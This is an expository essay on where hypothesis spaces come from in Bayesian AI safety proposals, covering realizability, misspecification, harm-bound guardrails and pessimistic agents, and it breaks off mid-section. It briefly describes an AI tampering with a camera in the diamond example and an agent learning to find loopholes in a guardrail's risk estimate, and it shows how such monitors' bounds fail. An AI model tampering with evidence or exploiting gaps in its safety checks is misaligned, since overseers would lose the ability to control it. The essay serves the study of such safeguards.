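# Where hypothesis spaces come from in Bayesian approaches to AI safety

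## What a hypothesis space is and where AI safety proposals use one

A hypothesis space is the set of possibilities over which a Bayesian learner spreads its belief. The learner, which may be a person or a program, starts with a probability for each possibility. As data come in, it raises the probabilities of the possibilities that made the data likely and lowers the rest. The rule for these revisions is a theorem of probability that few people dispute, but the theorem doesn't supply the set of possibilities, which a designer often chooses. Several AI safety proposals depend on such a set. Some use it to infer what people want, some to get an AI system to report what it knows, and some to put an upper bound on the probability that an action does harm.

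### One update, worked through

A learner has a coin that is either fair or loaded, and a loaded coin lands heads nine times in ten. Before any toss, the learner gives "fair" a probability of 0.8 and "loaded" a probability of 0.2, which together are the prior. The coin then lands heads three times in a row. The probability of this data under each hypothesis is called the likelihood, and it is 0.5³ = 0.125 for a fair coin and 0.9³ = 0.729 for a loaded one. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.1 for "fair" and 0.1458 for "loaded". Dividing each by their sum, 0.2458, makes them add up to one and gives the posterior, about 0.41 for "fair" and 0.59 for "loaded". The posterior becomes the prior for the fourth toss.

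With h for a hypothesis and D for the data, Bayes' rule is

P(h | D) = P(h) × P(D | h) / Σ P(h′) × P(D | h′)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ in the space.

Suppose we add a third hypothesis, that the coin has two heads, and give it a prior of zero. It fits the three tosses better than the other two hypotheses, with a likelihood of 1, but its posterior is zero because the likelihood is multiplied by the prior. The same happens if the coin lands heads a hundred times in a row. That result is certain with a two-headed coin and has about a 1 in 37,600 chance with a loaded one, yet the posterior for "two-headed" is still zero and nearly all the probability goes to "loaded". Every number would be the same if nobody had thought of two-headed coins, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero adds nothing to the sum.

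This is why the statistician Dennis Lindley advised reserving probabilities of zero and one for matters of logic, a principle he named Cromwell's rule. Someone who assigns zero probability to the moon being made of green cheese will not change their mind even if astronauts return with samples of it. The advice is sound, but it can only be applied to hypotheses that someone has thought of.

### Where the safety proposals use one

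Reward inference tries to learn what a person wants from what the person does. Ramachandran and Amir gave the problem its Bayesian form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). The hypotheses are reward functions, which assign a number to each state of the world, higher for states the person likes better. The designer defines the space by choosing what the states are and how large a reward can get. The designer also supplies the human model, an assumed rule for how rewards produce behaviour. The method that Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues present in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can learn from the raw pixels of an Atari game, but it still starts from the designer's prior over reward functions and an assumed human model.

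Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out, including facts that its overseers cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond and might tamper with the camera. The problem involves two hypothesis spaces. The first contains the ways the world might be as the AI's predictive model represents them, and training produces it without anybody choosing its variables. The second contains the ways the world might be as a human overseer thinks of them. A component called the reporter has to use the AI's model to answer questions posed in the human's terms.

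The third family computes a harm bound, an upper limit on the true probability that an action does harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), the hypotheses are theories of the world, each of which gives probabilities for what the system will observe and for harm. The mathematics takes a countable set of theories as given. The experiment uses a gambling machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. The researchers specified the set of theories themselves as 1,024 strings of ten zeros and ones, each fixing how an arm's features determine its average payout. They drew the true string from the same set. A later design, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), works with true-or-false statements in natural language, which are far too many to list by hand.

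### Truth inside the space, truth outside it

Realizability is the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the space and has a prior probability above zero. Such a prior is also said to have a grain of truth. Misspecification is the failure of realizability. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) calls a model correctly specified for data y if y ~ p(·; θ\*) for some θ\* in the space, and misspecified otherwise. Here θ\* is the label of a hypothesis, and the formula means that the data come from the distribution with that label. Jewson adds that the assumptions behind a textbook Bayesian analysis almost never hold in practice.

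Some false hypotheses are much closer to the truth than others, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is the average log-likelihood that a hypothesis loses per observation, compared with the truth:

KL(truth ‖ h) = average of [ log P(z | truth) − log P(z | h) ], for observations z that the truth generates.

Suppose the coin has two heads. Every toss then lands heads, which has probability 0.9 under "loaded" and 0.5 under "fair". The divergence from the truth is about 0.15 bits per toss for "loaded" and exactly 1 bit for "fair", so "loaded" is the closest hypothesis in a space that holds only those two. *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (2014) explains the divergence in terms of an average likelihood. In bits, it is minus the base-2 logarithm of the typical probability, per observation, that the hypothesis gives to what happens.

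*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* shows that for independent observations, KL(truth ‖ h) is the average amount by which each new observation raises the log-odds of the truth over h. A hypothesis with a small divergence therefore takes a long time to rule out. The order of the two arguments matters because, as *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence* (2026) explains, the divergence averages over data from whichever distribution comes first. If the coin is fair and the hypothesis is that it is two-headed, KL(truth ‖ h) is infinite, because tails has probability zero under the hypothesis and a single tail rules it out.

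The hypothesis closest to the truth may approximate it well or badly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to an alternative framework, gives two examples. In both, a learner assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the learner's estimate settles at one half, which is the correct frequency, but the learner misses the pattern. If the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the estimate never settles. At the end of each long run, the learner assigns a probability of about two-thirds to the face that just came up, which will not appear at all in the next run.

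### Three troubles that are not misspecification

A posterior can be misleading for other reasons, which need different remedies. Bengio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that even the exact posterior can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior, and that the system approximates it only as well as its computing power allows.

A poor prior over a good space is the mildest of these problems, given enough data. If the two-headed coin has a prior of one in a million instead of zero, 116 heads in a row make it as probable as "loaded", and further heads make it more probable. Jewson says that for models with finitely many parameters, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, while more data generally does not cure misspecification. But 116 tosses is a lot if the tosses are dangerous. A theorem in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) about how well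 an agent performs depends on how much weight the prior gives to the true environment, so a poor prior can reduce performance even when the truth is in the space.

In cases of ambiguity, the hypothesis space contains both the truth and a rival that predicts the same data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives an example with two theories of a harm signal. In one theory, the signal comes on when harm has occurred, and in the other, it comes on when somebody has recorded harm. As long as the recording works, each observation is equally likely under both theories, so their relative odds stay at their prior value however many observations there are. If the recording failed, the data would separate the two theories but would favour the wrong one for safety purposes, because the data consist of those records.

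Reward inference has the same problem. Ramachandran and Amir describe an expert who keeps choosing an action that may lead to any of three states. A high reward at any of them would explain the choice. Bajgar and colleagues note that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. In the diamond example, two reporters can give identical answers to every training question, although one translates what the AI knows and the other works out what a human would conclude from the video. Choosing between candidates that fit equally well requires a different kind of evidence or a reason to prefer one beforehand.

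Approximation error is a failure to compute the posterior accurately. The sum in Bayes' rule has 1,024 terms for ten yes-or-no features, and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Ramachandran and Amir avoid the sum with a sampling method that needs only the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues fit a family of bell curves to the posterior, and approximate again at several later steps. More computing power helps reduce this error, but more data may not. The error can also look like misspecification, because if a sampler never reaches the region containing the true hypothesis, the learner behaves as though that hypothesis were missing. Bengio and colleagues leave approximation error in harm bounds as an open problem, and also worry that the agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

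### Why the space cannot treat everything alike

Including every possibility and favouring none would avoid missing hypotheses, but the no-free-lunch theorems show that no prediction rule would then do better on average than guessing. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who predicts each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results from previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule is right all three times in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three, and wrong every time in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, each rule therefore has an expected error rate of one half.

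*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general version by counting functions. The learner gives equal prior probability to every function from n inputs to k outputs. After it observes the outputs for m inputs, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions still fit. For any input it has not seen, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions give each possible output, so the posterior probability of each output is 1/k, the same as its prior probability.

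Their example has nineteen inputs and nineteen outputs, numbered from 0. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. Most people would say 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the nineteen outputs. One of them, x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 with remainders taken after division by 19, sends 0 to 9. Restricting the space to the 361 straight lines gives the intuitive answer. But the cubics that begin x³ − 4x² also number 361 and include the function that sends 0 to 9, so the three observations give no reason to prefer the straight lines to these cubics.

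In all these examples, the true hypothesis has positive prior probability, so realizability holds, but the learner still learns nothing about the cases it has not seen. A useful prior has to leave some hypotheses out or weight them unequally. If there are uncountably many hypotheses, as there are for infinite sequences of coin tosses, some must individually have zero probability. At most ten hypotheses can have a probability of a tenth or more, at most a hundred can have a hundredth or more, and so on, so only countably many can have a probability above zero.

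How much these theorems prove is disputed. David Wolpert, who published early versions in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average presupposes a uniform distribution over possible worlds, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. George Boole had already seen the point in 1854: if each ball in a bag is independently as likely to be black as white, then past draws, with replacement, do not affect what to expect next. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years but, on the uniform assumption, is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. The objection seems right. It refutes the claim that all algorithms are equally good, but not a weaker claim that Sterkenburg and Grünwald themselves accept, that no rule working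 from data alone succeeds wherever some other rule would.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to learning from experience which hypotheses to favour. If every sequence of past and future problems is equally likely, the solved problems carry no information about the next one. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with a random function and surviving only if that function gives the right output each day. If all functions are equally common at birth, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

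So the restriction has to come from outside the data, and the two papers differ on what could justify it. Ebtekar and colleagues look for a single prior that suits every problem, and build it from the length of computer programs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that anyone needs such a prior. On their account, a Bayesian method takes data and a model as inputs, and we can ask only that it perform well relative to that model. That is a reasonable standard for a statistical method, but a safety guarantee of the same kind is only as good as the case for the model, and that case has to be made separately each time.

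## Realizability: the assumption behind Bayesian harm bounds

The harm bound of Bengio and colleagues is a guarantee of this kind. They intend it for a guardrail, a check that runs before each action and rejects it if its risk could be too high. They illustrate the bound with a committee of experts whose theories all fit the evidence equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the correct member may be outvoted. But the committee's highest estimate of harm is never below the correct member's, so it is a valid upper limit on the true risk.

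The paper's hypothesis space is a countable set of theories, which means they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, in a possibly infinite list. The posterior measures how plausible each theory is. A guardrail that took every far-fetched theory into account would reject almost everything, so the theorems are about how many implausible theories it can leave out without leaving out the true one. They all assume realizability, and therefore that the true theory has a positive prior.

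### When observations are independent

If the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, and no two theories give the same probabilities, the posterior of the true theory tends to 1. The proof relies on a 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob, which treats the true theory as a random draw from the prior. Doob showed that the posterior converges on the truth for every draw outside a set of exceptions whose total prior probability is zero. A theory with a positive prior cannot belong to that set, so the posterior converges on the true theory if its prior is positive. The set of theories has to be countable because, in an uncountable set, every theory might have a prior of zero, and the true one might be among the exceptions.

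To get a harm bound, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that the theory predicts, and picks the theory K with the largest product. Once the true theory T has the highest posterior,

posterior(T) × harm(K) ≥ posterior(K) × harm(K) ≥ posterior(T) × harm(T)

The left inequality holds because T has the highest posterior, and the right one because K has the largest product. Dividing by posterior(T) gives harm(K) ≥ harm(T), so the probability of harm under K is an upper bound on the true probability. This division requires posterior(T) to be above zero, so the truth must have a positive prior.

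Here is an example with three theories and one proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted harm | Product | Posterior ÷ total down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

C has the largest product, so the bound is 0.9. The theorem guarantees that the bound holds from some point on, but not how many observations that takes, and the bound can fail before then. Suppose C is true but has a posterior of only 0.005, with A at 0.6 and B at 0.395. B now has the largest product, so the bound is 0.02, although the true risk is 0.9.

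### When actions shape the observations

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. Without independence, the posterior probability of the true theory need not tend to 1. Bengio and colleagues prove that it is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. They do this by showing that W, which is 1 divided by that posterior, never rises on average.

The earlier coin, which is either fair or loaded, shows why. Suppose it is fair. With the prior of 0.8 on "fair", W starts at 1/0.8 = 1.25. If the next toss is heads, W rises to 1.45, and if it is tails, W falls to 1.05. A fair coin makes these equally likely, so the average is still 1.25.

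In general, write P(j) for the current posterior of theory j and P(z | j) for the probability it gives to the next observation z. Then

average of next W = Σ_z P(z | T) × [ Σ_j P(j) P(z | j) ] / [ P(T) P(z | T) ] ≤ 1 / P(T)

P(z | T) appears once because T generates the data and once because W tracks T's posterior. The two cancel, leaving a sum of at most 1/P(T), the current W. W is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that it does not rise on average. If the data come from anywhere else, the cancellation fails. With a loaded coin, the next W for "fair" averages 0.9 × 1.45 + 0.1 × 1.05 = 1.41, up from 1.25.

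Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a supermartingale that is never negative has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that cannot make money on average. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching twenty times what you paid, you could profit on average by waiting to sell at that price. W starts at 1 divided by the prior of the truth, which is finite only if that prior is positive. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the truth never falls below δ times its prior. For the fair coin and δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the posterior of "fair" ever falls below 0.04.

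This result leaves little room for improvement. The paper's argument for this uses two theories that disagree only about the first observation. Under the false theory it is certain to be a 1, and under the true theory it is a 1 with probability δ. If δ is 0.05 and the truth has a prior of 0.1, observing a 1 reduces the truth's posterior to about 0.0055. A 1 occurs one time in twenty, and no later observation can correct the posterior.

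### Which theories to heed

The guardrail can now ignore any theory whose posterior is lower than the true theory's posterior is ever likely to fall. It ranks the theories from highest posterior to lowest and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those above it. The theories it keeps form the credible set. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays in the credible set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set is an upper limit on the true probability of harm. The guarantee covers all actions at all steps at once, so if the posteriors are exact, an agent can't make a failure more likely by searching for actions the guardrail misjudges.

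In the table, C has 0.1 of the total posterior. At α = 0.2 it drops out and the bound is 0.02, while at α = 0.05 it stays and the bound is 0.9. If the true hypothesis had a prior of 0.1 and we want 95% confidence, the theorem requires α below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so C stays. The theorem therefore doesn't cover α = 0.2, the setting that gives the reassuring bound of 0.02.

It is therefore not enough for the true theory to have a positive prior. Whoever sets α needs a lower bound on that prior without knowing which theory is true. This is easy with a uniform prior over a finite list, because every theory has the same prior. But a longer list requires a smaller α. For 95% confidence, α has to be below about 0.00005 with 1,024 theories, and below about 0.00000005 with about a million. Adding theories makes the list more likely to include the true one, but it also makes the guardrail more cautious,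 because the guardrail then has to account for theories with ever smaller posteriors.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on the exploding ten-armed gambling machine. An arm's average payout is the number of features it shares with the hidden string, and individual payouts vary around that average. The researchers set the payout limit at the average one would expect from the best arm, so profit and safety conflict. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the agent picks arms at random but favours those with higher expected payouts. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four guardrails, which reject an arm if the estimated risk of an explosion exceeds a threshold:

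- one uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm;
- one uses the highest risk in the credible set;
- one averages the risk over the whole posterior;
- one cheats by using the true string.

The credible-set guardrail's results depended strongly on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost every arm, so both explosions and payouts were rare. It rejected few arms when α was near 1, so the agent earned more but often blew up the machine, and at the loosest threshold early explosions began to reduce earnings. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as averaging over the posterior. The largest-product guardrail was about as cautious as the credible-set guardrail with a low α, even though its theorem requires independent data and the data here were not independent.

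Even with the cheating guardrail, there were many explosions when the threshold was 0.1. Limiting the risk of each action still allows a high total risk over many actions. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

In a separate test, the agent chose arms uniformly at random, with no actions rejected and no explosions. The credible-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But for large α, the estimate was usually too low for actions with a true risk of one half. The good overall result came from less dangerous actions, where an error matters less.

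The experiment shows how much caution reduces the agent's payouts when realizability holds, but it doesn't test realizability itself, because the hidden string was always among the agent's hypotheses. The agent also knew the rule that turned strings into payouts. A natural next test would remove the true string from the agent's hypotheses.

### Pessimistic agents

The harm bound builds on earlier work about agents that plan for the worst case among plausible world models. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that seeks reward in an unknown environment. It collects the most probable world models until their combined posterior probability exceeds β, then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. Since such an agent would rarely explore, it sometimes hands control to a mentor, who may be a human.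 In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero.

Their safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. For any such event, for example a particular kind of catastrophe, we can define a pessimistic model that agrees with the true one until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Until then, no observation can separate the two models, so the ratio of their posteriors stays fixed. The true model's posterior is unlikely to collapse, so the pessimistic model's is unlikely to collapse either, and with β close enough to 1 the agent keeps taking the pessimistic model into account. It then expects zero reward after causing the event, so it does something else or calls the mentor, without anyone having to describe the event in advance.

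The probability that the agent is the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior of the gloomy twin. If that prior is 0.001, guaranteeing a probability of at most 5% requires a β of at least 0.99995. The proof assumes that the space contains both the true model and its twin. Cohen and Hutter remark that this assumption would be innocuous if the space contained all computable models, but that the posterior may then be intractable.

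The credible set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Its learner imitates a person and keeps a credible set of models of that person. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest that any model in the set assigns to that action, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to act. In a toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and the learner considers about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. The true model was in the hypothesis space, as in the bandit experiment.

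Cohen and colleagues write that in many contexts "the realizability assumption is infeasible", and that they have no general advice on estimating the prior of the truth. If that prior is ten times smaller and α shrinks in proportion, the worst-case limit on their measure of requests for help grows about 10,000-fold. They suggest letting the person act alone at first, because the resulting posterior can serve as a new prior and will usually give the truth more weight. This helps little if many rival models almost agree with the true one.

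*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* needs the true environment to be in the hypothesis space only for its performance theorem, not for its safety proof. The designer lets the agent believe that a huge loss is possible, although real rewards are never negative. When something unprecedented happens, the agent cannot rule out that the loss will follow, so it expects less reward and a mentor takes over. If the imagined loss is large enough relative to the length of the event's shortest description, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. The safety proof needs only a universal space, which contains, for every environment, a version in which disaster follows the new event. The weaker assumption is a real gain, but the guarantee is narrower than a harm bound because it does not quantify the risk of an action or cover harm from familiar behaviour. The agent is also uncomputable.

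### The circularity objection

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the harm bound, accepts the theorems but argues that their main assumption is as hard to check as safety itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. The bound holds only if the true theory is in the space and has a positive prior.
2. Anyone who relies on the bound therefore needs grounds for believing this.
3. For a system that works across open-ended domains, this means verifying that some theory in the space models the world correctly at the level of detail that matters for harm.
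4. Verifying that amounts to verifying that the system's world model is adequate.
5. Whether the world model is adequate is the safety problem that the bound should solve.

If so, checking realizability requires the same assurance that the bound was meant to provide. The critique adds that the theorem has no weaker version that applies when the assumption fails. It presents this as what the research programme still needs, not as a refutation.

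The fourth step does not follow directly from the third, because knowing that the truth is somewhere on a list is much less than knowing which item it is. The bandit's designers knew that one of 1,024 strings was correct, and the agent could use that to limit its risk before it had identified the string. The bound is therefore not strictly circular, since it turns confidence in a list into a limit on the risk of an action. The practical difficulty remains that nobody has such a list outside a toy problem. Nor can anyone tell from the posterior that the truth is missing, because its probabilities add up to one whether or not the list contains the truth.

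### Can the closest theory stand in for the truth?

Bengio and colleagues partly address this problem for independent data. They note that if the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest KL divergence from it, and these can take its place in the convergence result. Their remark concerns the posterior, so whether the harm bound still holds after this substitution is a separate question.

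The two-line proof still works with the closest theory in place of T, but it now shows only that the bound is at least as high as the probability of harm under that theory, which may be far below the true probability. Suppose a chemical plant records each day whether a gauge reads high and whether there is a leak. The gauge actually reads high on half of all days, and leaks occur independently on one day in 100. The space contains two theories. The first has the correct rate of high gauge readings but a leak rate of one day in 10,000. The second has the correct leak rate but has the gauge reading high on 70% of days.

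The theory that is wrong about leaks loses about 0.05 bits per day compared with the truth, and the theory that is wrong about the gauge loses about 0.13. So the posterior concentrates on the theory that underestimates leaks by a factor of 100. If the two start with equal priors, then after about 90 days of typical data this theory also has the larger product of posterior and harm, and the bound falls to 1 in 10,000. With more data, the other theory also drops out of any credible set. The KL divergence counts every error in predicting the data, whether or not it matters for safety, and a mistake about a rare event adds little to it.

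A small divergence does limit the error. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions give any event differ by at most √(D/2), where D is the divergence in natural logarithms. Here D is about 0.036, so the closest theory's probability of a leak can be wrong by at most about 0.13. A weaker guarantee is therefore possible when realizability fails, contrary to what the critique suggests. But using it requires an upper limit on the divergence between the closest theory and the truth, which is unknown. The guarantee also covers only events that appear in the data, in situations that come up as often as they did there, so it doesn't cover actions that nobody has tried, where a guardrail matters most.

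The substitution looks more promising for imitation. Cohen and colleagues conjecture that if the best available approximation of the person being imitated rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them either. An imperfect copy of a careful person can still be careful because the copy determines what the learner does, whereas a theory of a chemical plant does not change how often the plant leaks.

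The other reply is to hope that partial theories can yield bounds. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, says the results assume "a sufficiently broad prior" and compares partial theories to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such a theory might explain how a valve fails without modelling the rest of the plant. The paper lists deriving bounds from partial theories as an open problem, and suggests that doing so could remove the need for a single model that is right about everything. That would be a much weaker assumption, but some partial theory would still have to be right about the harm in question. There is also a technical obstacle, because Bayes' rule compares theories by the probability they give to the same data, and theories that cover different parts of the data can't be compared this way.

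Bengio and colleagues (2026) define safety in their later design, the Scientist AI, relative to the posterior instead of the true probabilities, so the safety theorem no longer requires the posterior to be right about the world. They leave open whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards, and their guarantee does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

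## What a posterior does when the truth is outside the space

A guarantee stated relative to a posterior is only as good as the posterior, so it matters how the posterior behaves when every hypothesis in the space is false. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the set of hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth as data accumulate.

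The reason is easiest to see with two hypotheses, A and B, and independent observations. Each observation z adds log P(z | A) − log P(z | B) to the log-odds of A over B. By the law of large numbers, the average of these additions settles at the difference between the two divergences. So after n observations

log-odds of A over B ≈ prior log-odds + n × [ KL(truth ‖ B) − KL(truth ‖ A) ]

The formula depends only on the difference between the divergences. If A has a divergence of 5 and B a divergence of 6, belief moves to A about as fast as if the divergences were 0 and 1, even though both hypotheses are far from the truth in the first case.

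For infinite spaces, which need extra conditions, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that belief gathers near the closest hypothesis if the prior puts enough weight in its neighbourhood and the space is not too complex. In one of their examples, a learner fits a curve to noisy data and wrongly assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. Under their conditions, the learner still finds the right curve, because the closest hypothesis is wrong only about the noise.

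### How routine outcomes decide the matter

In other cases the closest hypothesis is wrong about the one thing that matters, as it was about leaks at the chemical plant. The posterior can settle on such a hypothesis quickly and firmly. Suppose, for example, that a robot repeats the same job. Each time, it finishes quickly, finishes slowly or injures somebody, and the space contains two hypotheses about how often each outcome happens.

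| Outcome | Truth | A | B | Added to A's divergence | Added to B's divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.235 |
| Slow | 0.49 | 0.4999 | 0.18 | −0.010 | 0.491 |
| Injury | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.046 | −0.007 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.036 | 0.249 |

Each entry in the last two columns is the true probability of the outcome times the natural log of the ratio of the true probability to the hypothesis's, measured in nats. A understates injuries a hundredfold and B overstates them only twofold, but B is badly wrong about how often the robot is slow, and slow jobs are common.

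The divergences differ by about 0.213 nats per job. With equal priors, the typical odds after 100 jobs are e^21.3, or about 1.7 billion to one, in favour of A. The chance that nobody has been injured by then is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰), and in that case the odds are typically closer to a trillion to one.

An injury is 200 times as probable under B as under A, so each injury is strong evidence for B. But about 20 routine jobs cancel that evidence, and injuries happen only once in 100 jobs. If the routine outcomes kept their relative proportions, injuries would have to make up nearly 5% of all outcomes before the data favoured B, and by then the injury rate B predicts would also be too low.

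Before the first job, the learner's average prediction for an injury is (0.0001 + 0.02) / 2, or about 1%, which is almost exactly right. After 100 typical jobs, it is 0.01%, about a hundred times too low, even though the learner updated correctly on representative data. A harm bound computed from this posterior would fail as it did for the plant.

The hypothesis that better fits routine matters therefore survives. If the learner recorded only whether each job caused an injury, B would be closer to the truth, and typical odds after 100 jobs would be about 27 to 1 in its favour. If the learner also recorded the speed of each job, the odds would favour the other hypothesis. A designer could score hypotheses only on harm, but would need to know in advance which harm to record, and would learn slowly because harms are rare.

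The logarithm gives only limited protection against this. The penalty for an outcome grows without limit as its predicted probability approaches zero, and Jewson points out that this makes the closest hypothesis very sensitive to outliers and to small changes in the probabilities of extreme events. If A gave injuries zero probability, the first injury would eliminate it. But the penalty grows slowly, so A could give an injury a probability of one in ten trillion, with the difference added to slow jobs, and still be slightly closer to the truth than B.

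### The spread of a posterior

People also read a posterior's spread as a measure of how wrong the estimate could be. When the model is correct and smooth and has finitely many parameters, this is justified in large samples, because an interval that holds 95% of the posterior probability contains the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) showed in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that when the model is wrong, the posterior still approaches a bell curve, now centred near the closest hypothesis, but generally with the wrong width.

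Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is something else. Suppose a laboratory weighs an object repeatedly and assumes that the readings scatter with a standard deviation of 1 gram, when the true figure is 5 grams. After 100 weighings, with a flat prior, the 95% interval extends about 0.2 grams either side of the average. The average is typically off by 0.5 grams, so the interval contains the true weight only about 30% of the time. After 10,000 weighings, the interval and the typical error are both ten times smaller, so the interval still contains the true weight about 30% of the time. If the readings scattered less than the laboratory assumed, the interval would be too wide instead. Kleijn and van der Vaart note that the probability of such an interval containing the true value can be arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1.

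The laboratory's estimate at least approaches the right weight. The robot's learner also has the wrong estimate, which correcting the width would not fix. As its posterior for A tends to 1, the spread of its estimate shrinks to zero, but the estimate stays a hundred times too low. More data reduce the uncertainty about which hypothesis is closest to the truth, but they don't reduce the distance between that hypothesis and the truth, which is a fixed property of the space.

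### When two hypotheses are equally close

Berk found that if several hypotheses tie for closest to the truth, the posterior need not settle. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal*, show this with a fair coin. The space contains only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 20% of the time and that it lands heads 80% of the time. The two are equally wrong, but the posterior need not settle near one half for each.

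Each head multiplies the odds of "80%" by four, and each tail divides them by four. A fair coin can easily land 55 heads and 45 tails, which makes the odds 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, in favour of "80%". After 45 heads and 55 tails, they are about a million to one against it. In 100 tosses, the chance of odds at least this lopsided in either direction is more than one in three. Because the lead of heads over tails keeps returning to zero and changing sign, the learner will keep changing its mind forever, and it will be nearly certain most of the time.

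Exact ties are unusual. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) notes that the closest hypothesis is unique for a large class of well-behaved distributions, and Kleijn and van der Vaart call their own example of a tie somewhat artificial. Near-ties cause a milder problem. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, "80%" is the closer hypothesis, but after 50 tosses there is still about a 10% chance that the posterior gives more weight to "20%". If "80%" were true, that chance would be about 2 in 100,000.

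A different kind of tie occurs when many settings of a model make identical predictions, as they do in neural networks. The data can't distinguish these settings, but the posterior may still favour some over others. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, gives the example of a worker with a poor record. One explanation is that the worker has no ability, so circumstances make no difference. The other is that the worker has ability but circumstances cancel it exactly. Both fit perfectly, but the cancellation needs two quantities to take exact values, whereas lack of ability needs only one. There are therefore more settings close to "no ability" that fit almost as well, and together they carry more prior probability. As data accumulate, the worker comes to believe they lack ability, whatever prior they began with, provided it was smooth and positive everywhere. The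 data don't favour this explanation over the other, and it could be false.

### A regression that passes over the best model

Berk's theorem describes a limit, and a learner with limited data may be far from it. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this with linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics, in work published in shorter form in 2017. The task is to predict a number Y from up to 50 measurements. The learner considers 51 models. The first uses no measurements, the second uses only the first measurement, the third uses the first two, and so on up to all 50. The learner averages over the models, weighting each by its posterior probability. Every model assumes that the noise in Y has the same variance everywhere.

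The simulated data break this assumption. For each data point, the researchers toss a fair coin. On heads, all the measurements and Y are exactly zero, which makes the point "easy". On tails, Y is a tenth of the sum of the first four measurements, plus noise with a variance of 1/20. The model with four measurements can represent this relationship exactly, and it is also the closest in KL divergence, with a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two kinds of point. The space therefore contains a model that makes the best possible predictions, and is wrong only about the noise.

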